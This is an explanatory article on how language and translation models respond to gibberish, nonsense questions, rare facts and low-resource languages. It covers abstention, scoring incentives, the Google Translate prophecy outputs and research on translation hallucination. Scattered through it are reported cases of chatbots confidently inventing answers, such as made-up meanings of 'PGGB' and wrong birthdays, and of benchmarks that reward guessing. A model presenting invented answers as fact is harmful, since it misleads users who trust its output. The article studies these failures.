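# How language and translation models handle gibberish and unfamiliar input

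## Kinds of unfamiliar input and what a good response would be

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by choosing probable continuations. ChatGPT runs on one, and so, in a narrower way, does Google Translate. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, mostly ordinary sentences that people wrote for other people. Users also type accidental keystrokes, questions that make no sense, and sentences in languages that rarely appear in the training text. The models usually respond with fluent text anyway. In 2018 Google Translate turned repeated words into passages that read like religious prophecy, and in 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 answered "two" when a user asked how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen.

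Researchers call fluent output a hallucination when neither the input nor the facts support it. In translation, the term refers more narrowly to output detached from the source sentence. A model can instead abstain, which means withholding a substantive answer because the input is meaningless, unanswerable or beyond what the model has learned. How well a model abstains depends on whether its internal state is detectably different for unfamiliar input, whether its output reflects that difference, and how many good answers to ordinary questions it also withholds.

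### How a model produces text

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of "DEEPSEEK", which reaches a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. The model never receives the letters one by one, which helps explain why the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in the word, instead of one, in ten trials. More importantly for unfamiliar input, a modern vocabulary can represent any text because it includes pieces as short as a single character or byte. A string like "xq7vbb" therefore splits into tokens just as a sentence does, and no step of the process rejects it.

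The model then treats any text x as a chain of predictions:

p(x) = ∏ p(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, and x_<t is all the tokens before it. Training adjusts the model to give real text a high probability. To generate text, the system picks a token from the predicted distribution, appends it, and repeats until it picks a special token that marks the end.

A translation model does the same with one addition. It predicts each token y_t of the translation from the tokens already written and from the whole source sentence x:

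p(y | x) = ∏ p(y_t | y_<t, x)

The model assigns a probability to every possible next word of the target language, even when the source sentence x is meaningless.

Those probabilities always sum to one, with no share reserved for "none of these", so the model always produces something. "I don't know" is itself a string of tokens, and it appears only if it is selected over the possible answers. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified case in which, for each question about an arbitrary fact, the training text contains the right answer with some probability α and an abstention with probability 1 − α. If α = 0.95, a model that never saw a person's birthday and has learned only how people talk about birthdays spreads 0.95 over 365 dates, about 0.0026 for each, and leaves 0.05 for "I don't know". The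 abstention is about nineteen times as probable as any single date, but random sampling still produces a date 95 percent of the time. Always choosing the most probable token may not help either. If all the answers with dates open with "Her birthday is", that opening has a probability of 0.95, so the model chooses it before it reaches the choice between individual dates.

None of this makes hallucination logically necessary. Kalai and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that a system would never hallucinate if it used only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" for everything else. But such a system would be a very poor model of text, and the initial training rewards modelling text well.

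### Seven kinds of input

Unfamiliar inputs differ in what a person can make of them, and so in the response they deserve.

| Input | Example | What a person makes of it | A good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | "xq7 vbblr0 kzt;wp" | Nothing | Say that the input makes no sense |
| A repeated word | "dog" typed forty times | A word, but no message | Ask what the user wants |
| An under-trained token | "SolidGoldMagikarp" | An odd user name | Answer normally |
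| A nonsense question | The rainbows and Hawaii | Familiar words, no question | Say that the question makes no sense |
| An invented name | "When did the chemist Orla Vintrescu win the Nobel Prize?" | A clear question about nobody | Say that no such laureate turns up |
| A rare but meaningful question | The birthday of a little-known researcher | A clear question with one answer | Answer, or say "I don't know" |
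| A barely learned language | A sentence in Tsez, from Dagestan | Plain sense, to its speakers | Translate, or say that the language is out of reach |

Developers fix a model's vocabulary before the main training, sometimes using different text, so a string can get its own token but hardly ever appear in the training data. Such a token is called under-trained. For example, the Reddit username "SolidGoldMagikarp" is not difficult for a person to read, but it had its own token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

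To test a rare question, Adam Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if the date was known. The model gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01 in three attempts, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. Their theory links such errors to facts that appear only once in the training text. It predicts that if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

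It can be hard to tell whether an input is gibberish or a real but unfamiliar term. "PGGB" looks like a typo to most readers, but it is the name of a genomics program, the PanGenome Graph Builder. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what it stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

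An input is unfamiliar to a model, or out of distribution, when it is unlike the data the model was trained on, whether or not people understand it. A sentence in Tsez, for example, is out of distribution for most models but clear to people who speak the language. Kalai and colleagues suggest that even a question in plain English, whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, may be rare enough in training text to cause errors. That example is debatable, since the riddle is old and often repeated.

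Some nonsense is familiar to models. "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless scrambled Latin that designers use as filler, appears on countless web pages. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which the linguist Noam Chomsky made up in the 1950s as a grammatical sentence without meaning, has appeared in textbooks ever since. A model trained on the web should predict both easily, so both should have low perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of T tokens, perplexity is the probability the model gives the text, p(x), raised to the power −1/T. A filter that rejected every input with high perplexity would therefore reject the Tsez speaker's text and accept the filler. A sentence's meaning also stays the same across models, while its familiarity varies with their training data.

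### Answering, abstaining and refusing

A system can respond to any of these inputs by answering, saying that it does not know, saying that the input makes no sense, asking for clarification, or outputting nothing. "I don't know" suits the question about the unseen birthday, but it misleads as a reply to the rainbow question because it implies that a number exists. Asking for clarification suits an input that lacks information needed for an answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for abstention, gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg/kg. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner left out.

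A model outputs nothing by choosing the end token at the first step. A blank reply from a chatbot looks like a fault. A translation system has fewer options than a chatbot, because a reader would mistake "I don't know" in the target language for a translation of the source. If the input is random characters, returning nothing or copying the input unchanged is probably the best it can do, unless a separate component can show the user a warning.

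Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly as any response that refrains from directly answering, including one that adds caveats, answers only part of the question or points out what nobody could answer. Such a broad definition is hard to score automatically. They used another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge, and it was right on 88 percent of hand-labelled responses, so a gap of a few points between two systems may be due to the judge's errors. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), also counts partial abstention, such as a disclaimer followed by a guess. It excludes replies that ignore the question or quietly replace it with another, classing them as failures to follow instructions.

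Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, distinguish "safety refusal", in which a model declines a harmful or disallowed request that it may be able to carry out, from "epistemic abstention", in which it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. Both can be worded the same way. For example, "I can't help with that" is a refusal if the user asks for a weapon, but a badly phrased abstention if the input is a row of random letters. A test that counts every non-answer alike would overstate a model's caution about its own knowledge if the model was only turning down requests that contained alarming words.

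Wen and colleagues put both behaviours under the single heading of abstention, and their framework shows how the reasons fit together. It rates each exchange on three scales from 0 to 1:

- the query: how far anyone could answer the input at all;
- the model's knowledge: how confident the model is in its output, given the input;
- human values: how far the input and the output agree with ethical and social norms.

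The system abstains fully if any rating is 0 and answers if all are 1. Otherwise, the designer supplies a function that combines the ratings, such as a weighted average or a set of thresholds, and the result may be a partial abstention. As an example of a faulty query, the survey gives a question about who moved to Hollywood in 2004, paired with a passage about Holyrood in Edinburgh. Its example of a gap in the model's knowledge is a question about the occupation of Christoph Schlingensief, on whom a model may have little information.

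The values scale concerns refusal and can be set aside here. The other two scales sort the seven inputs fairly well. Random characters and nonsense questions fail on the query scale, while the rare birthday, the under-trained token and the sentence in Tsez pass on that scale but fail on the knowledge scale. A separate query scale is useful because confidence alone can miss nonsense. A model may give a high probability to "two rainbows", and Wen and colleagues note that it is difficult to capture whether a question has an answer using model confidence.

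Test collections cover some kinds of unfamiliar input better than others. *AbstentionBench* groups its questions into six scenarios: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent. Neither these scenarios nor the survey's examples include gibberish. The benchmark also labels each question as either answerable or unanswerable. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) objects that this leaves out questions that have an answer the model can't find, such as a very hard mathematics problem.

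### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−c) = p(1 + c) − c

This beats the 0 points for abstaining only if

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 3 the threshold is 3/4, or 0.75. An answer with an 80 percent chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70 percent chance loses 0.2. Kalai and colleagues, who use this rule to argue for new scoring of benchmarks, credit the idea of penalising errors to work by C. K. Chow from 1970 on recognition systems that may reject an input. (Their 2025 preprint pairs the threshold 0.75 with a penalty of 2, a slip: its own formula gives 3.)

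A test that counts only right answers has c = 0, so the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it raises the expected score only if a wrong answer loses less than 1/364 of a point.

Gibberish has no right answer, so p is 0 and the rule favors abstaining whenever a wrong answer carries any penalty. But a system has to estimate p, and its estimate may be badly wrong on exactly these inputs. The rule also scores all abstentions alike, although a user who asks an incomplete question gains more from a request for the missing detail than from "I don't know".

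Three measures describe how a system behaves over a set of inputs. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers. The error rate among answered inputs is the share of those answers that are wrong. Over-abstention is abstaining on an input the model could have answered correctly. Kalai and colleagues report figures for two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that all have answers. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

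| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 56.5% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 78.9% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini when only right answers count, but GPT-5-mini scores higher once each mistake subtracts more than about 0.08 of a point. When each mistake subtracts a full point (c = 1), both models score below zero, so a program that abstained on every question would beat them.

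Over-abstention is harder to measure, because nobody sees the answer that a model withheld. Wen and colleagues list a common substitute, the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. For GPT-5-mini this is 63.2 percent, which overstates the loss because many of the withheld answers would have been wrong. A second run, in which the instructions said that abstaining earned no points, gives a better estimate. The model abstained on only 1.5 percent of the questions, while right answers rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percent and wrong ones from 20.8 to 76.7 percent. Roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so by the rule above the original abstentions were worthwhile wherever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a tenth of a point.

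## Why translation models write fluent text for input they cannot read

In July 2018 people discovered that typing "dog" 19 times into Google Translate and translating it from Maori into English produced a religious prophecy. It opened with "Doomsday Clock is three minutes at twelve" and warned that the world was "increasingly approaching the end times and Jesus' return". Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported this and other cases that users had collected on Reddit. Repetitions of "ag", translated from Somali, produced passages about cubits, Deuteronomy and the "sons of Gershon". Some people blamed demons, and others suspected the text came from private emails.

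Google denied that the system had access to private messages. Its spokesman, Justin Burr, called the output "a function of inputting nonsense into the system", which does not explain why it was fluent English. Alexander Rush, who studied machine translation at Harvard, gave Motherboard a fuller explanation. In 2016, Google had moved to neural machine translation, in which a network learns from a huge number of sentences paired with their translations. Almost all of those examples look like human language, so the network learns to produce text that looks like human language for any input. Rush said that if the input is very different from the examples, the best translation the network can find will be fluent but unrelated to the input.

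The linguist Mark Liberman had offered a similar explanation more than a year earlier, in Language Log's *Electric sheep* (April 2017). Geoff Pullum had asked him why 18 to 24 repetitions of a two-character Thai sequence all became "This is how it is supposed to be", while 25 gave something else. Google's system was then a recurrent network, which carries a state forward from one token to the next. Liberman compared it to small recurrent networks that generate endless imitation Shakespeare after training on the plays. He thought such networks were inherently unstable far from their training data, and suggested that a separate component trained to recognise very unlikely input would stop most of the strange results. Google did not seem to have added one by June 2018. Language Log's *More Google Translate hallucinations on YouTube* (2018) reported that old examples had stopped working, apparently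 only because further training had replaced them with new ones.

None of this explains why the output was religious. Sean Colbath, a translation researcher at BBN Technologies, told Motherboard that Somali, Hawaiian and Maori have relatively little translated text, and guessed that Google had filled the gap with the Bible, which exists in many languages. Rush agreed that this could account for some of the output, and Motherboard found Old Testament verses that resembled the Somali examples. Burr would not say whether Google trained on religious texts. But Macduff Hughes, the head of Google Translate, said in The Verge's *Google's head of translation on fighting bias in language* (January 2019) that a model given gibberish outputs something common on the target side of its training data, and that for some languages the first translated material Google found was the Bible. He added that if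 the training data had been legal documents, the output would have been legalese.

Hughes confirmed the general cause, but he said only that it was "usually" the reason. Google did not publish the training data, so any link between a particular prophecy and a particular text is still conjecture. The "dog" prophecy mentions the Doomsday Clock, a creation of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which set it to three minutes to midnight in 2015 and 2016. The Bible therefore cannot be the prophecy's only source, and a modern religious tract or web page seems more likely.

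### How a translation loses its source

A neural translation system has an encoder, which turns each token of the source sentence into a list of numbers called a vector, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Before each new word, the decoder compares its current state with the encoder's vectors and takes a weighted average of them. This operation, called cross-attention, is the decoder's only access to the source. The decoder then combines the result with information about the words it has already written to predict the next word.

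In an ordinary sentence the source settles most of the choices. After "the", thousands of English nouns are possible, but a German source with "Hund" in that place makes "dog" far more probable than the rest. If the source is uninformative, cross-attention supplies nothing that favors one noun over another. The words already written then decide what comes next:

p(y_t | y_<t, x) ≈ p(y_t | y_<t)

The right-hand side of the formula is an ordinary language model of the target text in the training data. If that text is largely scripture and the decoder has written "the sons of", a name from the Book of Numbers is a likely continuation. The output is fluent because the decoder can still predict English from earlier English. The formula is only an approximation. The Thai output changed at the 25th repetition, so the source still had some influence.

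Researchers tested versions of this explanation between 2018 and 2023 on dedicated translation models, many of them small. The percentages below describe that older generation. General-purpose language models now rival purpose-built systems at translation, according to the University of Edinburgh. The experiments used real sentences, sometimes slightly damaged, rather than pure gibberish.

### Exposure bias

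In standard training, a decoder learns to predict each word of a human translation given the correct words before it. In use, it has only the earlier words it produced itself, which may be wrong. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Because the earlier words were always right in training, the decoder may come to depend on them too heavily, so that one bad choice leads to another.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether this contributes to hallucination by using a different method, minimum risk training. It samples several complete translations from the model, scores each against the human one, and moves probability towards the better ones. For a source x with human translation y, the quantity to minimise is

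risk = Σ P(ỹ | x) · Δ(ỹ, y)

The sum runs over the sampled translations ỹ. Wang and Sennrich used four per sentence. Δ is a penalty based on BLEU, a standard score for how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. Suppose a decent translation has probability 0.6 and penalty 0.3, and a hallucination has probability 0.4 and penalty 1. The risk is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58, and moving 0.2 of the probability from the hallucination to the decent translation lowers it to 0.44. Because the samples come from the model itself, the decoder is now trained on its own earlier words, including its mistakes.

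Wang and Sennrich trained German-to-English models on medical texts and tested them on IT, law, the Koran and subtitles. Two native German speakers judged the output, counting a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. After standard training, 33 percent of the translations from unfamiliar fields were hallucinations, compared with 1 percent for medical texts. Minimum risk training reduced the rate for unfamiliar fields to 26 percent. In models trained without label smoothing, a technique that discourages extreme probabilities, it reduced the rate from 35 to 29 percent.

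Their examples also support Hughes's point about training data. Given a Koran verse about not listening to those who deny the truth, the standard model produced "Do not drive or use machines", a warning typical of medicine leaflets. After minimum risk training, the output was "Do not apply to dleugner", which is poor English but keeps part of the source word "Ableugner" (denier).

The drop in hallucinations cannot be attributed to exposure bias alone, since minimum risk training also changes the goal from predicting single words to getting whole sentences right, and most of the hallucinations remained. Wang and Sennrich got more direct evidence by measuring the probability that the standard model gave to each word of a correct translation and of a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation had clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that, the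 two had similar probabilities, so once a decoder had started on the wrong sentence, there would be almost no penalty for finishing it. Minimum risk training widened the gap at later words.

The same weakness explains why searching harder for the best translation can backfire. Translation systems usually keep several partial translations in play at once, a method called beam search, and finally choose the most probable. These are the shares of hallucinations in the unfamiliar fields for the models with label smoothing:

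| Training | 1 candidate | 4 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| Minimum risk | 24% | 26% | 32% |

With 50 candidates, the search is more likely to keep a hallucination whose first few words have low probability, and that hallucination may later become more probable than the correct translation. The search is working as intended, so the error comes from the probabilities the model assigns.

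### One inserted token

Sentences from familiar fields can also set off hallucinations. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, a 2018 Google paper by Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (cited in later work under co-author Katherine Lee's name), triggered them by inserting a single token into sentences that the model had translated acceptably. The tests used common, mid-frequency and rare tokens, as well as punctuation, in different positions. Some of the resulting translations were grammatical but unrelated to the source. Others repeated themselves, stayed largely in the source language or jumped straight to the end.

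*Hallucination*, an online summary of the paper, reports that this worked for 73 percent of the sentences in a German-to-English test set when the decoder always chose the most probable next word, and for 48 percent with beam search. A sentence counted if any of the many insertions worked, so a single random insertion would succeed much less often. A very small Transformer, the type of network that modern language models use, was less susceptible, at about 15 percent on average.

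The group also tested Liberman's suspicion that instability was the cause. They replaced the recurrent units with a kind that cannot behave chaotically, and the hallucination rate rose significantly. This result and the Transformer's failures make it unlikely that the chaotic behavior of recurrent networks is the main cause. Adding damaged copies of all the training sentences to the training data, doubling its size, worked best. This mainly protected the model against the kinds of tokens and positions used in that training, so it is a limited defense against unanticipated input.

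### Memorised sentences

Why would one extra token derail one sentence and leave the next unharmed? Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, proposed that the vulnerable sentences are those the model has memorised. Their test compares translations with an adjusted BLEU score that looks only at single words and pairs of words. It runs as follows:

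1. Translate a sentence and compare the result with the human translation. Continue only if the score is above 0.09, which removes sentences that the model translates badly anyway.
2. Put a common token at the beginning of the sentence and translate it again.
3. Compare the new translation with the model's first one. If the score is below 0.01, so that the two have almost no words in common, count a hallucination.
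4. Repeat with the other tokens in the set.

To measure memorisation, Raunak and colleagues trained ten Transformers, each on a different random selection of about 101,000 sentence pairs from a set of 160,000. A sentence's memorisation value is the average quality of its translations by models that trained on it, minus the average quality by models that did not. A value near zero means that a model can translate the sentence using what it learned from other pairs, while a high value means that it needs to have trained on that sentence. The sentence "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", paired with the translation "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", had one of the highest values, 0.94.

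They then inserted 30 common tokens, one at a time, into each of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random others, making at most 3,000 insertions in each group. Of the memorised sentences, 51 hallucinated at least once, producing 431 hallucinations in total. One of the random sentences produced a single hallucination.

The size of the difference depends on the measure of translation quality used to calculate memorisation. The figures above use overlap in short runs of characters. With BLEU the counts were 42 and 2, and when the translation had to match the human one exactly, they were only 8 and 4. The experiment also shows a correlation, which might arise because the memorised sentences were odd, with strings of arithmetic, shouted commands and repeated noises. That oddness might make them hard to learn by general rules and also make their translations easy to disrupt.

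Other researchers have since used the test to compare training methods. *CipherDAug* (2022) describes a method that adds copies of the source sentences, written in a simple letter-shifting cipher, to the training data. The ordinary Transformer hallucinated on 23 test sentences, and this method reduced that number by 40 percent.

### How bad training pairs produce different failures

Models also hallucinate on undamaged sentences, and Raunak and colleagues sorted these failures into two types. A detached hallucination is fluent but unrelated to the source. One of their models turned a German sentence about the need for stricter checks into a speech that began "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An oscillatory hallucination is a wrong translation that keeps repeating phrases. A sentence about producing 30 million pizzas became a repetitive passage in which the US "has been" in one thing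 after another.

Raunak and colleagues suspected that each type of hallucination comes from a particular kind of error in the training data. Developers collect much of that data by automatically matching sentences on web pages, and some of the matches are wrong. To test the idea, they added 21,000 wrong pairs to 160,000 ordinary ones, using four different patterns of wrong pairs, and trained a model for each pattern. They checked the translations of 21 sentences by hand. The table gives the number of hallucinations among the 21, calculated from the percentages they reported.

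| Wrong pairs added | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Different sources, each with a different wrong translation | 7, none oscillatory | 3, none oscillatory |
| Different sources sharing 21 wrong translations | 9, of which 8 copied a training sentence | 2, both copies |
| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different wrong translations | 16 oscillatory | 10 oscillatory |
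| 21 sources, each with one wrong translation repeated 1,000 times | Reproduced the wrong translations | Reproduced the wrong translations |

When many different source sentences share a few translations, the model learns to produce those translations for almost any input, including sentences it never saw in training. For example, it translated a German remark about an unpleasant situation as a footballer's comment on a victory. This pattern most resembles the Somali scripture, although nobody outside Google can check whether its data contained such pairs. When one source sentence has 1,000 conflicting translations, no continuation is clearly the most probable, and the decoder appears to fall back on common phrases and cycle through them. The model had seen the test sentences for this second case in training, paired with wrong translations, so the result is weaker evidence about unfamiliar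 input.

The damage barely changed the models' BLEU scores, a common measure of translation quality. On a standard test, the clean German-to-English model scored 33.65, and the four damaged models scored between 33.26 and 34.03. A developer who looked only at BLEU might have preferred the model that repeated itself.

Such errors can also spread from one model to the next, because developers often train new models on translations written by older ones. Raunak and colleagues used an automatic method to estimate the number of hallucinations in a set of translations. The estimate was 41 for the original training data, 120 when the clean model rewrote the translations, and 688 when the model trained on 21 shared wrong translations rewrote them instead.

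However, a detached hallucination is not always a copy. The GDELT Project's *Experiments with machine translation* describes a flawless but invented sentence that a system produced when translating from a language with little training data. A web search found no match for it.

### How much the source contributes

If the words already in the translation simply determined what came next, the source should contribute less to a hallucination than to a good translation. Earlier researchers found this when they forced a model to continue from random opening words. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, tested it on hallucinations that a model had produced by itself. They damaged English sentences by deleting letters, capitalising words or inserting a token, and collected 2,200 cases in which this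 changed a good Chinese translation into an unrelated one. In one case, deleting a few letters from a sentence about the group Republicans Abroad changed its translation into a notice that website administrators may delete comments.

For each word of the output, they traced the prediction back through the network and divided the credit for it among the source tokens x_i and the earlier output words y_j. The shares for step t add up to one:

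Σ R_t(x_i) + Σ R_t(y_j) = 1

The source's share of the contribution was slightly higher in the hallucinations, by about 0.1, but it was distributed differently. In a good translation, the important source tokens change as the decoder moves through the sentence, whereas in a hallucination a small group of tokens, mostly near the beginning of the source, kept contributing in the same proportions from one word to the next.

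The source can strongly influence a hallucinated translation without helping the model choose the next word. An influence that stays the same throughout may push the whole output towards one topic or one memorised sentence, but it cannot indicate which part of the source to translate next, so the model has to rely on the words it has already written.

Part of the problem seems to arise before the decoder writes anything. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, trained a simple add-on to predict translated words from the vectors that a model first looks up for its source tokens. The add-on was right 39 percent of the time across a set of TED talks, but only 28.6 percent of the time for the sentences that led to hallucinations. They also blamed cross-attention, because removing it from the decoder's last layer almost eliminated this difference.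 That evidence is weaker, because accuracy then fell to about 5 percent for both groups, which left little room for a difference.

Xu and colleagues used their finding to build a detector, a tiny network with nine inputs that describe how much the first and last source tokens contribute and how little the pattern changes from word to word. They trained it on about 1,000 of the artificial examples and tested it on undamaged sentences that bilingual annotators had labelled. The measure below, AUC, is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen translation that is not a hallucination. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

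| Detector | German to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Source contributions | 91.4% | 96.5% |
| LASER, which compares the meanings of source and translation | 89.5% | 75.3% |
| XLM-R, a language model trained on artificial hallucinations | 45.6% | 93.3% |
| The translation model's own probability | 37.7% | 49.8% |

The last row shows that, in the models Xu and colleagues tested, a translation's probability did not help identify hallucinations in one language pair and was misleading in the other. Correct translations with rare words often scored low, while hallucinations made of common words could score high. These results give reason to doubt a reader's comment under *Electric sheep*, which supposed that Google's system would rate its strange translations as very unlikely to be correct if it could report that likelihood.

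The detector's results are weaker when hallucinations are rare. Hallucinations made up 45 percent of the annotated German test set and 27 percent of the Chinese one, far more than a user would encounter. Xu and colleagues therefore also ran the detector on 10,000 ordinary news sentences and checked the 20 it ranked as most suspicious. Of these, 45 percent were real hallucinations. Requiring LASER to agree and using stricter thresholds raised the precision to 89 percent, but this combination flagged only nine sentences.

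The method also needs access to the translation model's internals, which users of a commercial service do not have. It can also miss hallucinations that begin with a long stretch of rare or unseen tokens. In one such case, the model translated a German legal clause about goods shipped for exhibition into an English sentence containing "you will be exclusive", and the detector did not flag it.

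## Hallucination in systems with too little training data

A translation system can lack training data for a subject, such as computer manuals, or for a whole language. In *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019) studied unfamiliar subjects by comparing a neural system with the older statistical kind, which assembles a translation from short phrases matched between the two languages. They trained both on 1.1 million pairs of German and English sentences from medical texts, then tested them on IT, law, the Koran and subtitles.

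Judged by BLEU, the two systems were equally bad outside medicine, with averages of 11.8 for the statistical system and 11.7 for the neural one. On medical text they scored 58.4 and 61.5. One of the researchers then checked 100 sentences from each field without knowing which system had produced which translation. The researcher compared each translation with its source to judge whether it was adequate, and read it without the source to judge whether it was fluent. These are the results for the unfamiliar fields:

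| | Statistical | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | 57% | 84% |
| Inadequate but at least partly fluent | 4% | 35% |

The neural system failed more often, and its failures were harder to recognise. About two in five of its inadequate translations were at least partly fluent, compared with one in fourteen for the statistical system. For example, it translated a German line meaning "But be subtle about it" as a statement about drug levels in patients with kidney problems. One person made these judgments but classed only 2 percent of the human translations as hallucinations, so errors of judgment can't explain the neural system's rate of 35 percent.

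Müller and colleagues attribute the difference to a mechanism that makes a statistical system cover the whole source sentence. Because of this mechanism, unfamiliar text tends to come out as broken English that still contains some of the right words. A neural decoder has no such mechanism and can generate English as an ordinary language model would, without following the source.

Unknown words are only part of the problem. About a fifth of the words in the IT test were missing from the medical training data, and the share was nearly as high for the Koran and the subtitles. Yet the neural system scored 17.1 BLEU on IT, against 1.1 on the Koran and 3.4 on subtitles. Training on all five fields raised its average score on the four non-medical ones from 11.7 to 35.4. The best of the other remedies trained the model so that the source sentence could be reconstructed from the translation, but this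 lowered the hallucination rate only from 35 to 29 percent and made the output less fluent.

### Languages with few translations

*Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues, 2023) examined the M2M-100 family, which had far more training data. These models learned to translate among 100 languages from 7.5 billion sentence pairs, most of them in well-resourced languages. The study also included SMaLL100, a small model trained to imitate the largest M2M-100 model. The researchers tested the models on translating between English and 32 other languages, in both directions. They counted hallucinations with automatic detectors set to raise few false alarms, so the true rates may be higher.

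| Model | Parameters | Low-resource | Mid-resource | High-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, small | 418 million | 15.2% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| M2M, medium | 1.2 billion | 12.5% | 0.11% | 0.010% |
| M2M, large | 12 billion | 11.2% | 0.03% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 2.4% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

A few languages with very high hallucination rates raise the average for low-resource languages. The median rate for the three M2M models was between 1.4 and 2.9 percent, but the medium model hallucinated on nearly half of the sentences in some language pairs with little or no direct training data, such as Afrikaans to Zulu.

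The largest M2M model has about 29 times as many parameters as the smallest. It produced almost 90 percent fewer hallucinations in mid-resource languages, but only about 25 percent fewer in low-resource ones. SMaLL100 did much better in low-resource languages with about 6 percent of the training data. Its developers used the same number of sentence pairs for every translation direction, so the common languages did not dominate. They also gave it a decoder with 3 layers instead of 12, which Guerreiro and colleagues think makes it depend more on the encoder's representation of the source. SMaLL100 combines both changes, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Its lower hallucination rate also did not mean that it translated better overall.

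The type of hallucination also changed with the amount of data. Repetitive output was the main failure in better-resourced languages, while fluent text detached from the source was more common in low-resource ones. Some of the detached text was abusive. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language, and the same toxic passages appeared for different source sentences and in different models. The researchers found exact matches in the web text used to build the training data. This looks like a natural case of the effect that Raunak and colleagues produced deliberately by pairing many source sentences with a few wrong translations. Larger models did not reliably produce fewer of these toxic passages.

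Unfamiliar subjects, by contrast, made little difference. The models did not hallucinate consistently more on TICO-19, a set of sentences about the COVID-19 pandemic, than on text from Wikipedia. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that the billions of web sentences used in training already cover medicine. For these models, broad training had largely fixed the hallucination on unfamiliar subjects that Müller and colleagues found, but not the problems caused by too little data in particular languages.

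The researchers also tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They left it out of the counts above because their detector for detached text needs access to a model's internals, which they did not have for ChatGPT. Small changes to the source, such as misspellings, caused ChatGPT to hallucinate in 0.06 percent of cases for low-resource languages and 0.18 percent for mid-resource ones. Its failures also differed in kind from those of the other models. The output was in the wrong language, included added text or stated that no translation was possible, and most of these failures disappeared when the researchers sampled again.

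### Abstaining and inventing on the same sentences

*Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) compares newer systems in 36 languages on the 2,100 test sentences of TICO-19. The systems were Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and five language models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. The hardest languages were Dinka, from South Sudan, and Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde, both spoken in and around northern Nigeria. The table gives the share of sentences for which a model said it could not translate ("declined") or returned nothing ("blank"). A dash means the researchers listed no such cases.

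| Direction | Claude Haiku 4.5, declined | GPT-4o, declined | GPT-4o, blank | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinka to English | 62% | 3% | 11% | – |
| Kanuri to English | 35% | 7% | – | – |
| Fulfulde to English | 18% | – | 4% | – |
| English to Dinka | 45% | 24% | – | 55% |
| English to Kanuri | 37% | 9% | – | 79% |
| English to Fulfulde | 4% | – | – | 4% |

Bansal and colleagues call the declined translations "refusals", but Claude's were abstentions, because they cited its lack of reliable knowledge of Dinka. GPT-4o's were vaguer. One contained only an apology and a statement that the model could not translate the text. Every model received the same instruction to translate in one line without explanations. This may have discouraged abstention, so the rates could differ with another prompt.

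Gemini returned a translation for every Dinka sentence. Four evaluators compared 42 of its English translations with the correct English and gave them an average of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is the minimum for use in a crisis. Gemini's translations from Hindi averaged 4.77. Depending on the evaluator, 38 to 60 percent of the Dinka translations contained critical errors, and 19 to 33 percent were usable.

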